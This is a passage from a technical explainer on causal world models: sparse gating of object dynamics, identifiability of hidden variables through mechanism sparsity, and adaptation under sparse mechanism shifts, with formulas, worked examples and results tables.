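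After Thakkar and colleagues added inputs about contact and collected more varied data, the gated model succeeded in 23 per cent of attempts and random actions in 15 per cent, while the dense model still never succeeded. The gated model's three training runs scored 25, 15 and 30 per cent, with 20 attempts each, so its advantage over random actions was not statistically significant. It consistently outperformed the dense model, but the dense model is a weak baseline because planning with it worked less well than ignoring predictions altogether.

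### A missing dense model

The dense network also had a harder task because it had to output each box's full position and angle. To keep a box still, it had to reproduce the box's current coordinates exactly, whereas a dense network that predicts changes would only have to output zero. Thakkar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a dense network that predicts changes, so their results can't separate the effect of predicting changes from the effect of handling each box separately.

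Among their intermediate models, one that used the same network for each box and predicted full positions had an error of 0.239 with three boxes. Predicting changes instead lowered the error to 0.221, and adding the gate lowered it to 0.116. Predicting changes helped little when the model handled boxes separately, but it might help much more in a network that handles them all together. The same problem does not affect the prediction experiments with GateL0RD, because Gumbsch and colleagues trained every network, including the standard ones, to predict changes.

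## Using sparsity to recover the variables from raw observations

Nearly all the methods so far start from variables that somebody supplied, such as the position of each puck or a mask for each object. A robot with a camera receives only pixels, so it has to find the variables as well as the arrows between them. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this combined task causal representation learning. It is harder than learning the graph alone, because very different sets of variables can explain the same images.

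### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose that two independent hidden numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, follow the same bell curve and determine each image through a fixed function, $x=f(z)$. Plotted as points on a plane, pairs of these numbers form a round cloud. The cloud looks the same after a 45-degree rotation, so the rotated coordinates are also independent and follow bell curves. A second function, which undoes the rotation and then applies $f$, produces exactly the same images from the rotated coordinates.

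Rotations are the simplest case, but one can also twist the cloud by turning each point through an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. This bends straight lines into spirals but leaves the distribution unchanged. There are infinitely many such twists, and no number of images can show which coordinates are the original ones.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that this problem is general. If the hidden variables are independent and can be mixed by any nonlinear function, the data do not determine the variables. This is called the non-identifiability of nonlinear independent component analysis. If the mixing function is linear, the variables can be recovered as long as they are not Gaussian.

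### Time and actions as extra evidence

Along with each image, a world model receives what came before it and the action the agent took. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, proved that this information can be enough to recover the hidden variables if those variables affect one another sparsely or the actions affect them sparsely. Their proof covered only certain families of probability distributions and certain graphs. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions.

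Their model has two parts:

$$x^t=f(z^t)+n^t,\qquad p(z^t\mid z^{<t},a^{<t})=\prod_i p\big(z^t_i\mid \mathrm{Pa}(z^t_i)\big).$$

In the first part, a smooth, invertible function $f$ turns the hidden variables into an image, with a little random noise $n^t$. The second part is the product formula for causal dynamics, now applied to hidden variables, whose parents can come from any earlier step. Two tables of zeros and ones record the arrows, $G^z$ for those from past variables and $G^a$ for those from actions.

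Both papers use the running example of a tree, a robot and a ball on a line. A remote control moves the robot, the robot can knock the ball along, and both can run into the tree. The learner receives only the images and the commands.

A learner cannot discover the original order of the variables or their units, so the aim is to recover the variables up to relabelling and rescaling. If the learner finds the function $\hat f$, the map $v=f^{-1}\circ\hat f$ translates the learned coordinates into the true variables. The representation is disentangled if each true variable depends on exactly one learned coordinate. Mechanism sparsity regularisation is meant to achieve this by choosing, among the models that fit the data, one with as few arrows as possible.

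### What mixing does to the arrows

If the learned model and the true one fit the recordings equally well, their predictions must agree once $v$ has translated between them:

$$\log\hat p(z^t\mid z^{<t},a^{<t})=\log p\big(v(z^t)\mid v(z^{<t}),a^{<t}\big)+\log|\det Dv(z^t)|.$$

Here $Dv$ is the Jacobian of $v$, the table of its partial derivatives, and the last term corrects for the way $v$ stretches space. Now differentiate both sides, first with respect to the current variables and then with respect to an action. The last term doesn't contain the action, so it drops out:

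$$\hat H=Dv(z^t)^\top H.$$

$H$ is the true model's table of second derivatives, with a row for each variable and a column for each action, and $\hat H$ is the learned model's. When each variable follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and constant variance $\sigma^2$, the entries have a simple meaning:

$$H_{i\ell}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\frac{\partial\mu_i}{\partial a_\ell}.$$

Each entry then measures how strongly action $\ell$ affects the expected value of variable $i$. If there is no arrow from the action to the variable, the entry is zero. This result depends on the product formula. If one variable could affect another within the same time step, the first would appear in more than one factor, and the entry might not be zero even without an arrow.

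In this equation, the Jacobian of $v$ mixes the rows of the true table to produce the learned one. Mixing a row of zeros with a row that contains nonzero numbers usually fills in the zeros, so requiring $\hat H$ to be as sparse as $H$ rules out most mixing. For arrows from past variables, the same calculation puts a Jacobian on each side of $H$, giving $\hat H=Dv(z^t)^\top H\,Dv(z^\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the earlier step.

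Take two pucks that never meet, each with its own motor that shifts it along a line. The true model has two action arrows, one from each motor to its puck. Rotating the variables by 45 degrees gives the coordinates $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_2-z_1)/\sqrt2$, which are the pucks' average position and the gap between them, apart from scale. If the first motor pushes its puck by one centimetre, both coordinates change by 0.71. The same is true of the second motor:

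$$\hat H=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix}0.71&0.71\\-0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotated model fits the recordings equally well but has four action arrows instead of two. Only quarter, half and three-quarter turns keep the number at two, and these just swap the pucks or reverse their directions.

### When the mixed model has fewer arrows

Mixing doesn't always add arrows. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example in which the rotated model can have far fewer. The next state is

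$$z^t=Wz^{t-1}+a^{t-1}e_1+\text{noise},$$

where $W$ is symmetric, the noise is equally strong in every variable, and $e_1$ means that the action affects only the first variable. Simon's building with its leaky inner walls is a system of this kind if one of the rooms has a heater.

In a building with two rooms, suppose each room's next temperature is 90 per cent of its own current temperature plus 10 per cent of its neighbour's. The true graph has four arrows from current to next temperatures and one from the heater. The building can also be described by the sum of the temperatures and the difference between them. Heat passing through the wall leaves the sum unchanged and shrinks the difference by a fifth at each step, so each depends only on its own previous value, but the heater affects both. The new graph therefore has two temporal arrows and two action arrows, four in total instead of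 five.

The gap widens with more rooms. If three rooms all share walls, and the walls differ in thickness, the true graph has nine temporal arrows and one action arrow. A rotation can always make a symmetric $W$ diagonal, and rotating equal, independent bell-curve noise doesn't change its distribution. The rotated model therefore fits just as well with three temporal arrows and, in general, three action arrows. A learner that minimises the total number of arrows will choose this six-arrow model over the true one with ten.

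A separate limit on the number of action arrows rules out the mixed model, because that model has three and the true model has only one. The theorems use separate limits for $G^a$ and $G^z$. But a limit of one action arrow fixes only the heated room's temperature. The learner could still replace the other two rooms' temperatures with their sum and difference, since the heater affects neither room.

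The temporal graph can't rule out the mixed model here because $W$ is the same at every step, and the theorem about temporal arrows requires the influence of past variables to vary with circumstances. If the rate at which heat passed through the walls varied in enough different ways, every model that fitted perfectly would need at least nine temporal arrows, so no three-arrow model would fit perfectly. Even then, the temporal graph wouldn't show which variables were the rooms, because every variable has the same connections in a graph with every possible arrow.

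### Wrong variables or different ones

The mixed variables are not obviously wrong, because they predict every temperature as well as the room-by-room description does. Physicists often choose such combinations because variables that evolve separately are easier to work with. Simon also used the rooms' average temperatures to describe the building's long-term behavior.

Lachapelle and colleagues count the mixed model as entangled because their definition assumes a true function $f$ whose inputs are the "natural factors of variations". But in the rooms example, nothing in the recordings makes a room more natural than a sum over rooms. The choice starts to matter when there is a change that the recordings don't include. If somebody opens a window in room 1, one mechanism changes in the room-by-room description, but all three change in the mixed description. Rooms are therefore better for a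 learner that has to adapt to open windows. The sum may be better if the learner only has to forecast the heating bill, which fits Lange and Kording's view that a causal model only has to be good enough for the agent that uses it.

### Which graphs separate every variable

Even when the learner finds the right graph, some variables may stay mixed. We give each learned coordinate the same number as the true variable it matches. For action arrows, true variable $i$ can depend on learned coordinate $j$ only if every action that affects variable $i$ also affects variable $j$. For temporal arrows, it can depend on $j$ only if every parent of $i$ is also a parent of $j$ and every child of $i$ is also a child of $j$.

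Complete disentanglement follows if no variable $j$ other than $i$ itself meets all these conditions. Write $\mathrm{Ch}$ for children, $\mathrm{Pa}^a_i$ for the actions that affect variable $i$ and $\mathrm{Ch}^a_\ell$ for the variables that action $\ell$ affects. The graphical criterion is that, for every $i$,

$$\Big(\bigcap_{j\in \mathrm{Ch}_i}\mathrm{Pa}_j\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcap_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}_i}\mathrm{Ch}_j\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcap_{\ell\in \mathrm{Pa}^a_i}\mathrm{Ch}^a_\ell\Big)=\{i\}.$$

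An action can be useful even if it moves more than one object. If three actions each move a different pair out of three objects, each object is the only one moved by both of the two actions that affect it, so the criterion is met.

The tree, robot and ball meet this condition even without actions. The tree depends only on itself, the robot on itself and the tree, and the ball on all three. But if the robot tries to follow the ball, the graph gains an arrow from the ball to the robot. The robot and ball then have the same parents and the same children, so the theory guarantees only that the tree is separated from them. Lachapelle and colleagues call this partial disentanglement.

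They also show that the criterion always holds if each variable affects itself and no two variables affect each other. It can also hold when variables do affect each other, as in a ring of twenty variables where each is affected by itself and its two neighbours. The criterion holds there because no variable's parents are all among another variable's parents.

The open table with a gripper and three pucks fails completely. Any two objects can collide, and a collision affects both, so every object has the same parents and children. The simulated robots of Pandaram and colleagues would do little better. If the cheetah's 17 permanent zeros are all in the column for its position along the track, as their number suggests, the theory would separate that position from the other 17 variables but leave those 17 mixed together. The motor commands would not help, because each affected every variable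 at some point.

These failures come from using a single graph for all states. The paper leaves "contextual sparsity", in which objects interact only in particular situations, to future work. Baumgartner and colleagues' result on local graphs is a step in that direction, but it concerns hidden parameters such as mass.

### Effects that vary enough

The theorems also require what Lachapelle and colleagues call sufficient influence. Suppose that an action of size $a$ moves one variable by $a$ and another by $2a$, and that the variables have no memory of earlier steps. The combination $(2z_1-z_2)/\sqrt5$ doesn't respond to the action. A model that uses this combination and $(z_1+2z_2)/\sqrt5$ as its variables has fewer action arrows than the true model, one instead of two, so minimising arrows leads to the wrong variables.

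If the action moves the second variable by $a^2$ instead, it affects every fixed combination of the two variables. The column of second derivatives is proportional to $(1,2a)$, which gives linearly independent columns $(1,0)$ at $a=0$ and $(1,2)$ at $a=1$. In general, an action that affects $k$ variables must produce $k$ linearly independent columns as circumstances vary. An action that affects a single variable meets this condition as long as its column is not always zero.

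The corresponding condition for temporal arrows is more demanding. A graph with nine arrows needs nine linearly independent tables of second derivatives, which is one reason the heated building, with its constant $W$, does not meet the condition. If there are no recorded actions and the next state depends only on the current one, the general version of the condition can hold only in trivial cases. A weaker version is enough when each variable follows a bell curve of constant width, but the dynamics must still be nonlinear.

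The "action" in these theorems can also be a label that records which intervention took place. Komanduri and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value regardless of its parents, from soft ones, which only change how it depends on them. The theorems cover both, and the learner doesn't need to know which variables an intervention targeted. In a system without memory, an on/off switch that alters two variables at once is a problem because it produces only one column. In a system with memory, the switch's effect can depend on the previous state, so it can produce different columns.

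### Experiments with ten hidden variables

To test the theory, Lachapelle and colleagues generated datasets of a million examples each from ten hidden variables, which a random neural network turned into observations of twenty numbers. They then trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses observations into a few coordinates and reconstructs the observations from those coordinates, with a switch added for each possible arrow. The 2021 version penalised the number of arrows. The 2026 version instead capped the number, at first allowing every arrow and then gradually lowering the cap over the first half of training.

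They measured success by pairing each true variable with one learned coordinate and averaging the correlations. An untrained network scores about 0.37, while one trained directly on the true variables scores 1.00.

In one dataset, each action affected two neighbouring variables, and the amount of random variation also depended on the actions. The learner scored 0.70 without a limit on arrows and 0.98 with one. Even without the limit, a linear combination of all the learned coordinates predicted the true variables with a correlation of 0.97. The limit mainly separated variables that the learner had already captured in mixed form, so these results don't show that the limit would improve predictions of the next observation.

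When the actions had purely linear effects, which violates sufficient influence, the limit raised the score only from 0.62 to 0.86. In a similar violation with temporal arrows and no actions, the limit did not improve the score.

The researchers also drew graphs at random. The table shows the results when only actions affected the variables.

| Chance of each action arrow | Score without limit | Score with limit | Share of arrows wrong, with limit |
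|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 21% |

The sparsest graphs were not the best for recovering variables. With ten actions and a 10 per cent chance for each arrow, about a third of the variables have no arrow from any action, so the actions provide no information about them. At 90 per cent, nearly all the variables respond to nearly all the actions, so the limit does little to help recover them.

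The results for temporal arrows were different because every variable also affected itself. The limit raised the score from 0.66 to 1.00 at 10 per cent and from 0.63 to 0.99 at 20 per cent. At 40 per cent the score reached only 0.82, although nearly all these graphs should have allowed complete separation. This was probably because the learner had trouble finding the graph, as it got 27 per cent of the arrows wrong.

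For these random graphs, the experimenters set the limit to the true number of arrows, which a user would not know. On four other datasets that should allow complete separation, they also tried a method that chooses the limit without access to the true variables. After they excluded graphs with fewer arrows than variables, the method picked the limit that gave the most accurate graph on three of the four.

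### Conditions that cameras break

The proofs assume unlimited data, a perfect fit and a known number of hidden variables. They also assume that no variable affects another within the same time step. Lachapelle and colleagues argue that this last assumption is reasonable if the recordings are frequent enough, because no cause travels faster than light. But world models often skip frames, so a chance disturbance can spread from one object to the next between two recorded states.

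The function from variables to images must also be invertible, so that every image determines the whole hidden state. A puck behind a box breaks this condition. So do two identical pucks, because swapping them gives the same image. A single image doesn't show velocity either, but this is a smaller problem because the theory lets a variable depend on several earlier steps, so a model can work with positions alone.

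A less obvious assumption is that every variable can take any value, regardless of the past and of the other variables' values. Solid pucks on a table violate this assumption because they cannot overlap and the table has edges. It is hard to tell from the experiments how much this matters in practice, because their hidden variables could take any combination of values and their observations were vectors of twenty numbers, not photographs. Other researchers have applied the sparsity approach to synthetic video and single-cell biology.

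Komanduri and colleagues write that identifiability implies robustness and generalisation, which is a stronger claim than the proofs support. A network can recover the positions of the pucks perfectly from images like those in its training data and still give the wrong positions for an unfamiliar arrangement. The coverage argument depends on both separate variables and an encoder that still works on new combinations of them.

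### Other routes to the same variables

Some methods avoid one or another of these conditions by using different information. CITRIS, which Phillip Lippe and colleagues published in 2022, also learns from sequences of images in which interventions change some variables, but it requires the targets of each intervention as input. A later version, also tested on images, allows effects within a time step. Mechanism sparsity doesn't require the targets, and it can sometimes work without interventions.

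BISCUIT, from the same group in 2023, doesn't need the targets either. It assumes instead that an action influences each variable only through a yes-or-no event, such as whether a robot's hand is touching an object. Lachapelle and colleagues observe that the model is otherwise similar to theirs. The assumption suits switches and doors better than it suits a motor whose effect on an object varies continuously.

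Another approach assumes sparsity in the function that produces the observations, so it doesn't depend on actions or dynamics. In their 2022 work on structural sparsity, Zheng and colleagues assume that each hidden variable influences only some of the observed quantities, and that these patterns of influence differ enough to tell the variables apart. This could suit fixed sensors that each respond to a few causes, but it suits cameras less well. A puck covers only a few pixels in any one image, but it can slide anywhere on the table, so over the whole dataset every pixel depends on every puck. The method is therefore limited in the same way as causal graphs, because the sparsity is local rather than fixed.

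In 2025, Brady and colleagues proposed a more flexible principle called interaction asymmetry. It holds that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways to produce an image than parts of different objects do. Higher-order derivatives of the image function measure that complexity at each point, so the principle allows objects to move around the scene. It recovers one block of variables for each object but does not separate the variables inside a block, such as a puck's position and its colour. That may be enough for an object-centric world model, since its graph connects whole objects.

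### A causal layer for existing world models

The most direct way round non-identifiability is to show the learner the true variables during training. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulator data. The method adds a layer between a world model's encoder, which turns images into hidden variables, and the network that predicts the next state. The layer comes from CausalVAE, an earlier method for still images that links hidden variables by a learned graph. Training penalises cycles in this graph but not the number of arrows. It also pulls the hidden variables towards the simulator's true state, which the model doesn't need after training. The paper proves that the learner finds the right graph, but assumes that this alignment has already fixed the coordinates completely.

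They added the layer to eight models in each of four environments and tested counterfactual predictions. In the test, they altered the current state, for example by shifting a body to one side, and used the simulator to compute what would happen next. The model then had to pick the simulated outcome from a set of candidates. The share of correct first choices rose in 21 of the 32 model-environment pairs, fell in 10 and stayed the same in one.

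The paper highlights an average gain of 102.5 per cent in an environment with three bodies that attract one another. This figure is the average of eight relative gains, several of them from a very low base. The average score rose from 12.4 to 23.7 per cent, and two-thirds of that rise came from two of the eight models, which each rose from about 11 to 41 per cent.

Some ordinary predictions got much worse with the extra layer. One model's accuracy at picking the right image ten steps ahead in the chemistry environment fell from 78 to 25 per cent. Another model's accuracy one step ahead fell from 99.5 to 16 per cent. All the main comparisons used one random seed, so it is hard to say how many of the smaller changes were due to chance.

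An experiment that removed one component at a time raises doubts about how much the causal layer contributes. In the three-body environment, one model scored 11.5 per cent on the counterfactual test before any changes and 31 per cent with the full method. With the causal layer bypassed and the rest of the training kept, it scored 27.7 per cent, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the training procedure. Learning to predict several steps ahead contributed little, since the model scored 30.7 per cent when it kept the causal layer but trained only on single steps. Without the alignment to the simulator's state, accuracy on ordinary predictions fell from 91 to 9 per cent, so the method depends heavily on supervision that real cameras don't provide.

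Ding and colleagues report that the learned graph in this environment matches the overall pattern of physical influences. It can't include all of them, because gravity acts in both directions between each pair of bodies and a graph without cycles can include only one of the two arrows.

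## When only a few mechanisms change between environments

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds that small changes in a distribution "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously" (Schölkopf et al.), provided that the factors are the true causal mechanisms. For example, if a model describes each room of a building separately, opening a window in one room changes only that room's mechanism.

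The hypothesis can hold even when the graph is dense. The open table's fixed graph has all twenty arrows, but waxing puck 2 still changes only one of the four mechanisms. A model with a completely dense graph could therefore adapt by relearning only that mechanism.

Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries, but the stations stand at different altitudes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the stations are high up in one country and a fifth in the other:

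| Share of stations | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Cold, among high stations | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cold, among low stations | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cold | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| High, among cold stations | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| High, among warm stations | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A model that predicts temperature from altitude, $P(A)P(T\mid A)$, uses the first three rows, and only the first row changes. A model that predicts altitude from temperature, $P(T)P(A\mid T)$, uses the last three, and all of them change. Within either country, the two models fit equally well.

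### Adapting after the cause changes

A causal model should need fewer new examples to adapt if only one part of it is out of date. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, tested this with two variables, A and B, where A caused B and each took ten values. One model stored $P(A)$ and $P(B\mid A)$, and the other stored $P(B)$ and $P(A\mid B)$. The experimenters trained both on plentiful data, then changed $P(A)$ at random and updated the models on new examples one at a time.

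Over 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster. Its lead was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough examples the two models became equally accurate.

Bengio and colleagues explain the result by counting parameters. A distribution over ten values has nine free probabilities, and a table of ten such distributions has 90. The causal model has to relearn only the nine in $P(A)$, while the reversed model has to relearn all 99 of its parameters. The causal model's table for $P(B\mid A)$ is still correct, so the new examples don't shift it consistently in any direction.

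They then used the speed of adaptation to infer which variable is the cause. The learner begins unsure and gradually raises the probability of the direction whose model adapts faster. They acknowledged that the causal model's advantage would have been smaller if $P(B\mid A)$ had changed instead.

### Adapting after the effect changes

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that the advantage can even reverse. They point out that the usual guarantees for gradient descent don't depend on how many parameters need updating. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. After $T$ examples, the expected gap between the adapted model and the new distribution is at most

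$$\frac{\delta/c+cB^2}{2\sqrt T},\qquad \delta=\lVert\theta^{(0)}-\theta^*\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ sets the step size, $B$ limits the size of the gradients, and $\delta$ is the squared distance from the old parameters to the new ones. When the cause changes, $\delta$ is at least $K$ times larger for the reversed model, where $K$ is the number of values each variable can take. This supports the earlier result.

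For a change in the effect, they considered an intervention that sets the effect $Y$ at random, regardless of the cause $X$. Write $s$ for the scores from which a model computes its probabilities, and $s^*_Y$ for those of the new distribution. The distances are then

$$\delta_{\text{causal}}=\sum_x\lVert s_{Y\mid x}-s^*_Y\rVert^2,$$

$$\delta_{\text{reversed}}=\lVert s_Y-s^*_Y\rVert^2+\sum_y\lVert s_{X\mid y}-s_X\rVert^2.$$

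The causal model has a separate row for each value of the cause, so it must learn the new distribution $K$ times. The reversed model learns it once and otherwise only has to remove the dependence between the variables. If the new distribution is far from the old one, the reversed model's parameters need to change less. The parameter counts would instead suggest a slight advantage for the causal model, which has 380 parameters to relearn when $K=20$, against 399 for the reversed model.

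In their main experiment with twenty values, the reversed model adapted faster after changes to the effect. Its lead was smaller than the causal model's lead after changes to the cause, so an even mix of changes still favoured the causal model. When they generated the original distributions differently, the causal model had only a slight lead after changes to the cause, and neither model had a clear lead after changes to the effect. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) reports the same pattern as the main experiment, with the causal model adapting faster after changes to the cause and the reversed model adapting faster after changes to the effect.

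These results apply only partly to world models. A world model predicts the next state from the current one and usually doesn't model how often each current state occurs. If boxes start in new places, the causes have changed, but a model with the right mechanisms needs no relearning. If the physics changes, the mechanism of an effect has changed, and the causal model can lose its advantage. But the alternative to a sparse world model is a dense one that also predicts forwards in time, and neither paper compared the two.

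### Counting changes to find the direction of an arrow

The order of time settles the direction of most arrows in a world model. It doesn't help when the recordings are too coarse to show which of two events came first, or have no time order. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* uses changes between environments instead. For each candidate graph $G$, the method compares every pair of environments and counts the conditional distributions that differ:

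$$\mathrm{MSS}(G)=\sum_j\sum_{e<e'}\mathbf 1\big[P^{e}(X_j\mid \mathrm{Pa}^G_j)\neq P^{e'}(X_j\mid \mathrm{Pa}^G_j)\big].$$

For the weather stations, the graph with an arrow from altitude to temperature scores 1, because only $P(A)$ changes. The reversed graph scores 2, so the method selects the first. If altitude's effect on temperature had also changed, both graphs would score 2 and the method could not choose between them.

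The graphs can also tie by coincidence. Suppose half the stations in each country are high, but in the second country 90 per cent of high stations and 10 per cent of low stations are cold. The overall share of cold stations stays at one half, so each graph has one changed distribution. The proofs assume that effects never cancel like this.

Perry and colleagues proved that the true graph never scores higher than a rival. It becomes the only graph with the lowest score, with probability approaching 1, as the number of environments grows. If every mechanism has the same probability $\rho$ of differing between two environments, the probability of success with $n$ environments is at least

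$$1-M\big[1-\rho(1-\rho)\big]^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor},$$

where $M$ is the number of graphs that fit a single environment equally well. Three variables that all influence one another in some order have six such graphs. To guarantee a 95 per cent chance of finding the right one, the formula requires 34 environments when $\rho=0.5$ and 102 when $\rho=0.1$. It also requires 102 when $\rho=0.9$. The method therefore learns most when about half the mechanisms change, because very sparse shifts leave many pairs of environments with nothing to compare.

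In simulations with six variables and error-free tests, comparing pairs of environments recovered the whole graph given enough environments. Pooling all the data didn't determine any further edge directions, because every mechanism had changed somewhere in the pool. With tests on finite samples, the pairwise method found more of the directions than pooling did, but made somewhat more mistakes when each environment had few samples.

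They also tried the method on measurements of eleven proteins under nine experimental conditions. It started with the links from the accepted network and chose only their directions. Most of these directions matched the network, and the others involved links that biologists consider cyclic or ambiguous.

### Re-estimating a few numbers

A world model can use sparse shifts more directly by keeping most of itself fixed in a new environment. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, give each environment $k$ a short list of numbers $\theta_k$, called change factors. The next value of variable $i$ is

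$$s'_i=f_i\big(c_i^{s}\odot s,\;c_i^{a}a,\;c_i^{\theta}\odot\theta_k,\;\epsilon_i\big),$$

where the masks $c$ determine which variables, actions and change factors reach the mechanism, and $\epsilon_i$ is noise. All environments share the functions and masks. Training penalises both the number of arrows and the differences between the environments' change factors.

The agent's policy also takes the change factors as input. In a new environment, the agent gathers a little data, estimates $\theta$ and acts without further training of the policy.

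The main test was balancing a pole on a cart under different gravity, different cart masses or both. The table shows average scores over 30 runs for an agent given the true state and 50 samples from the new environment. "Within range" means the new value lay within the range seen in training.

| Change | No adaptation | Better of two rival methods | AdaRL without masks | AdaRL | Trained in the new environment |
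|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, within range | 1,099 | 1,647 | 1,941 | 2,218 | 2,486 |
| Gravity, outside range | 205 | 435 | 440 | 508 | 694 |
| Mass, within range | 749 | 2,140 | 1,946 | 2,260 | 2,678 |
| Mass, outside range | 371 | 973 | 875 | 1,002 | 1,406 |
| Both, within range | 365 | 1,261 | 1,157 | 1,428 | 1,984 |
| Both, outside range | 337 | 648 | 596 | 689 | 939 |

Most of the improvement comes from the change factors, which tell the policy which environment it is in. Even without masks, they raised the score to between 1.8 and 3.2 times that of an agent that didn't adapt. The masks, which remove arrows from the causal graph, added another 14 to 23 per cent, a gain that was statistically significant in five of the six rows.

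The masks helped more when the agent worked from images and the environments differed in the amount of visual noise, raising the score by 41 per cent within the training range and 80 per cent outside it.

*Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022) has the related aim of discovering modular world models from interventions. SPARTAN also kept its weights fixed and tuned a short vector when adapting from five recordings.

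### Changes that continue over time

AdaRL assumes that the change factors stay constant within an environment. But wind can rise while a robot is running, and a motor can wear out. *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets the change factors evolve over time, with $\theta_t$ depending on $\theta_{t-1}$. The agent learns to predict these changes as well as the state. Most of the methods in the paper's comparison put all the changes into a single shared vector.

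The table shows final scores averaged over ten runs, where higher is better. "Told the changes" means the agent received the true wind, mass or speed.

| Robot and change | Standard agent | Best rival | Factored adaptation | Told the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, wind | −113.4 | −70.1 | −32.6 | −24.4 |
| Cheetah, one joint disabled | −30.5 | −17.3 | −15.1 | −9.6 |
| Cheetah, wind and target speed | −105.3 | −38.6 | −36.2 | −15.2 |
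| Four-legged robot, mass | −6.1 | −5.5 | 6.3 | 31.3 |
| Four-legged robot, mass and target speed | −8.7 | 21.5 | 40.2 | 43.0 |

The cheetah's wind and target speed changed between episodes, while the four-legged robot's mass changed continuously in the fourth row and between episodes in the last row. Separate change factors should help most when several things change at once. They clearly did for the four-legged robot, but for the cheetah the method's lead over the two best rivals was not statistically significant. When Feng and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, they found that the factored representation contributed most.

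They also identify a limit on what the agent can adapt to. An agent trained while gravity varied would do badly if the wind began to vary instead, because it has no change factor for wind. A change factor can switch off an existing arrow in the model but can't add a new one.

In both studies, the experimenters chose to change at most three quantities at once. The results show that adapting a few numbers works well when a shift is sparse, but they can't show how often natural shifts are sparse.

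### Genes switched on and off in single cells

Biologists can alter a chosen gene in a cell and then measure the activity of thousands of others. They choose the gene, but not how far its effects spread. Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, used such data to test a model that assumes each perturbation affects only a few hidden factors. A factor is meant to represent a biological process. For perturbation $a$ and factor $i$, the model is

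$$z_i\mid a\;\sim\;\gamma_i^a\,\mathcal N(\mu_i^a,1)+(1-\gamma_i^a)\,\mathcal N(0,1),$$

where the switch $\gamma_i^a$ is 1 if the perturbation shifts the factor and 0 otherwise. A neural network turns the factors into gene activity. With 100 perturbations, the prior gives each switch about a 1 per cent chance of being on, although the data can override this.

In simulations with 15 factors, Lachapelle and colleagues' 2021 sparsity penalty raised the average correlation between learned and true factors to 0.72, compared with 0.47 for a similar model without it. Lopez and colleagues' version did even better and had no penalty weight to tune.

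The first real dataset contained about 105,000 leukaemia cells, with one or two altered genes in each perturbed cell. The experimenters held out the 30 perturbations with the largest effects. For each one, they re-estimated the distribution of the factors but kept the network fixed. They then scored how well each model explained the cells, with lower scores indicating a better fit.

Lopez and colleagues' model scored 775.3, and the model with the older penalty scored 776.0. A similar model without sparsity scored 777.9, which was worse than the 776.3 of an ordinary autoencoder trained without the perturbation labels. These differences are small, though larger than the variation of about 0.1 between training runs. Sparsity seems mainly to have offset the harm from using the labels.

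On a second dataset, the experimenters held out whole biological pathways, one at a time. The new model beat the others in most of these tests. This is stronger evidence of transfer because the held-out genes had different functions from those in training.

None of the models used a sparsity penalty when adapting to the held-out perturbations. The scores therefore show whether the learned factors were useful for new perturbations, not whether those perturbations affected only a few factors. Lopez and colleagues found that each perturbation they plotted affected several factors. They point out that researchers often measure cells hours or days after the intervention, by which time feedback may have spread the effects to other pathways. A long time step can therefore make a shift look dense, just as it adds indirect arrows to a causal graph.

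### Gravity, cameras and other people's goals

A change in gravity alters three of the four mechanisms in the table, so it is a dense shift for a learner that refits whole mechanisms. It is a sparse shift for AdaRL, because a single change factor can have arrows to every mechanism that gravity affects. This works only because AdaRL has trained under several values of gravity and learned how that factor affects the mechanisms. A learner meeting its first change in gravity would have no such factor to adjust.

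The number of mechanisms that change when one of the cheetah's joints is disabled also depends on which variables the model includes. In Pandaram and colleagues' data, every motor command affected every state variable at some point, so disabling a motor alters the mechanisms of all 18 variables. If the model includes each motor's torque as a separate variable, the failure alters only one mechanism.

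Moving a camera can change every pixel while leaving the objects and their physics unchanged. The shift is dense if the model's variables are the pixels, but if they are the objects' hidden positions, only the function that produces the images has changed. Huang and colleagues proved that in this second case the best policy, as a function of the hidden state, stays the same. The agent still has to learn how the new images relate to the state, which may be most of what it has to learn.

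What their theorem implies depends on how a change between environments is described. In their own experiments, they rotated the images of the video game Pong to change its dynamics. One could equally describe the rotation as turning the camera, and under that description the theorem implies that the policy doesn't need to change.

When another agent acquires a new goal, only its own behaviour changes at first. In one version of the Pong game used to test SPARTAN, the left paddle moves away from the ball instead of following it, which changes one mechanism. But other agents may learn from experience. If one driver starts cutting into queues, nearby drivers may begin to leave smaller gaps, so that after a few weeks many mechanisms have changed. Feng and colleagues changed the target speeds and positions of the learning agent itself, and left problems with several agents to future work.

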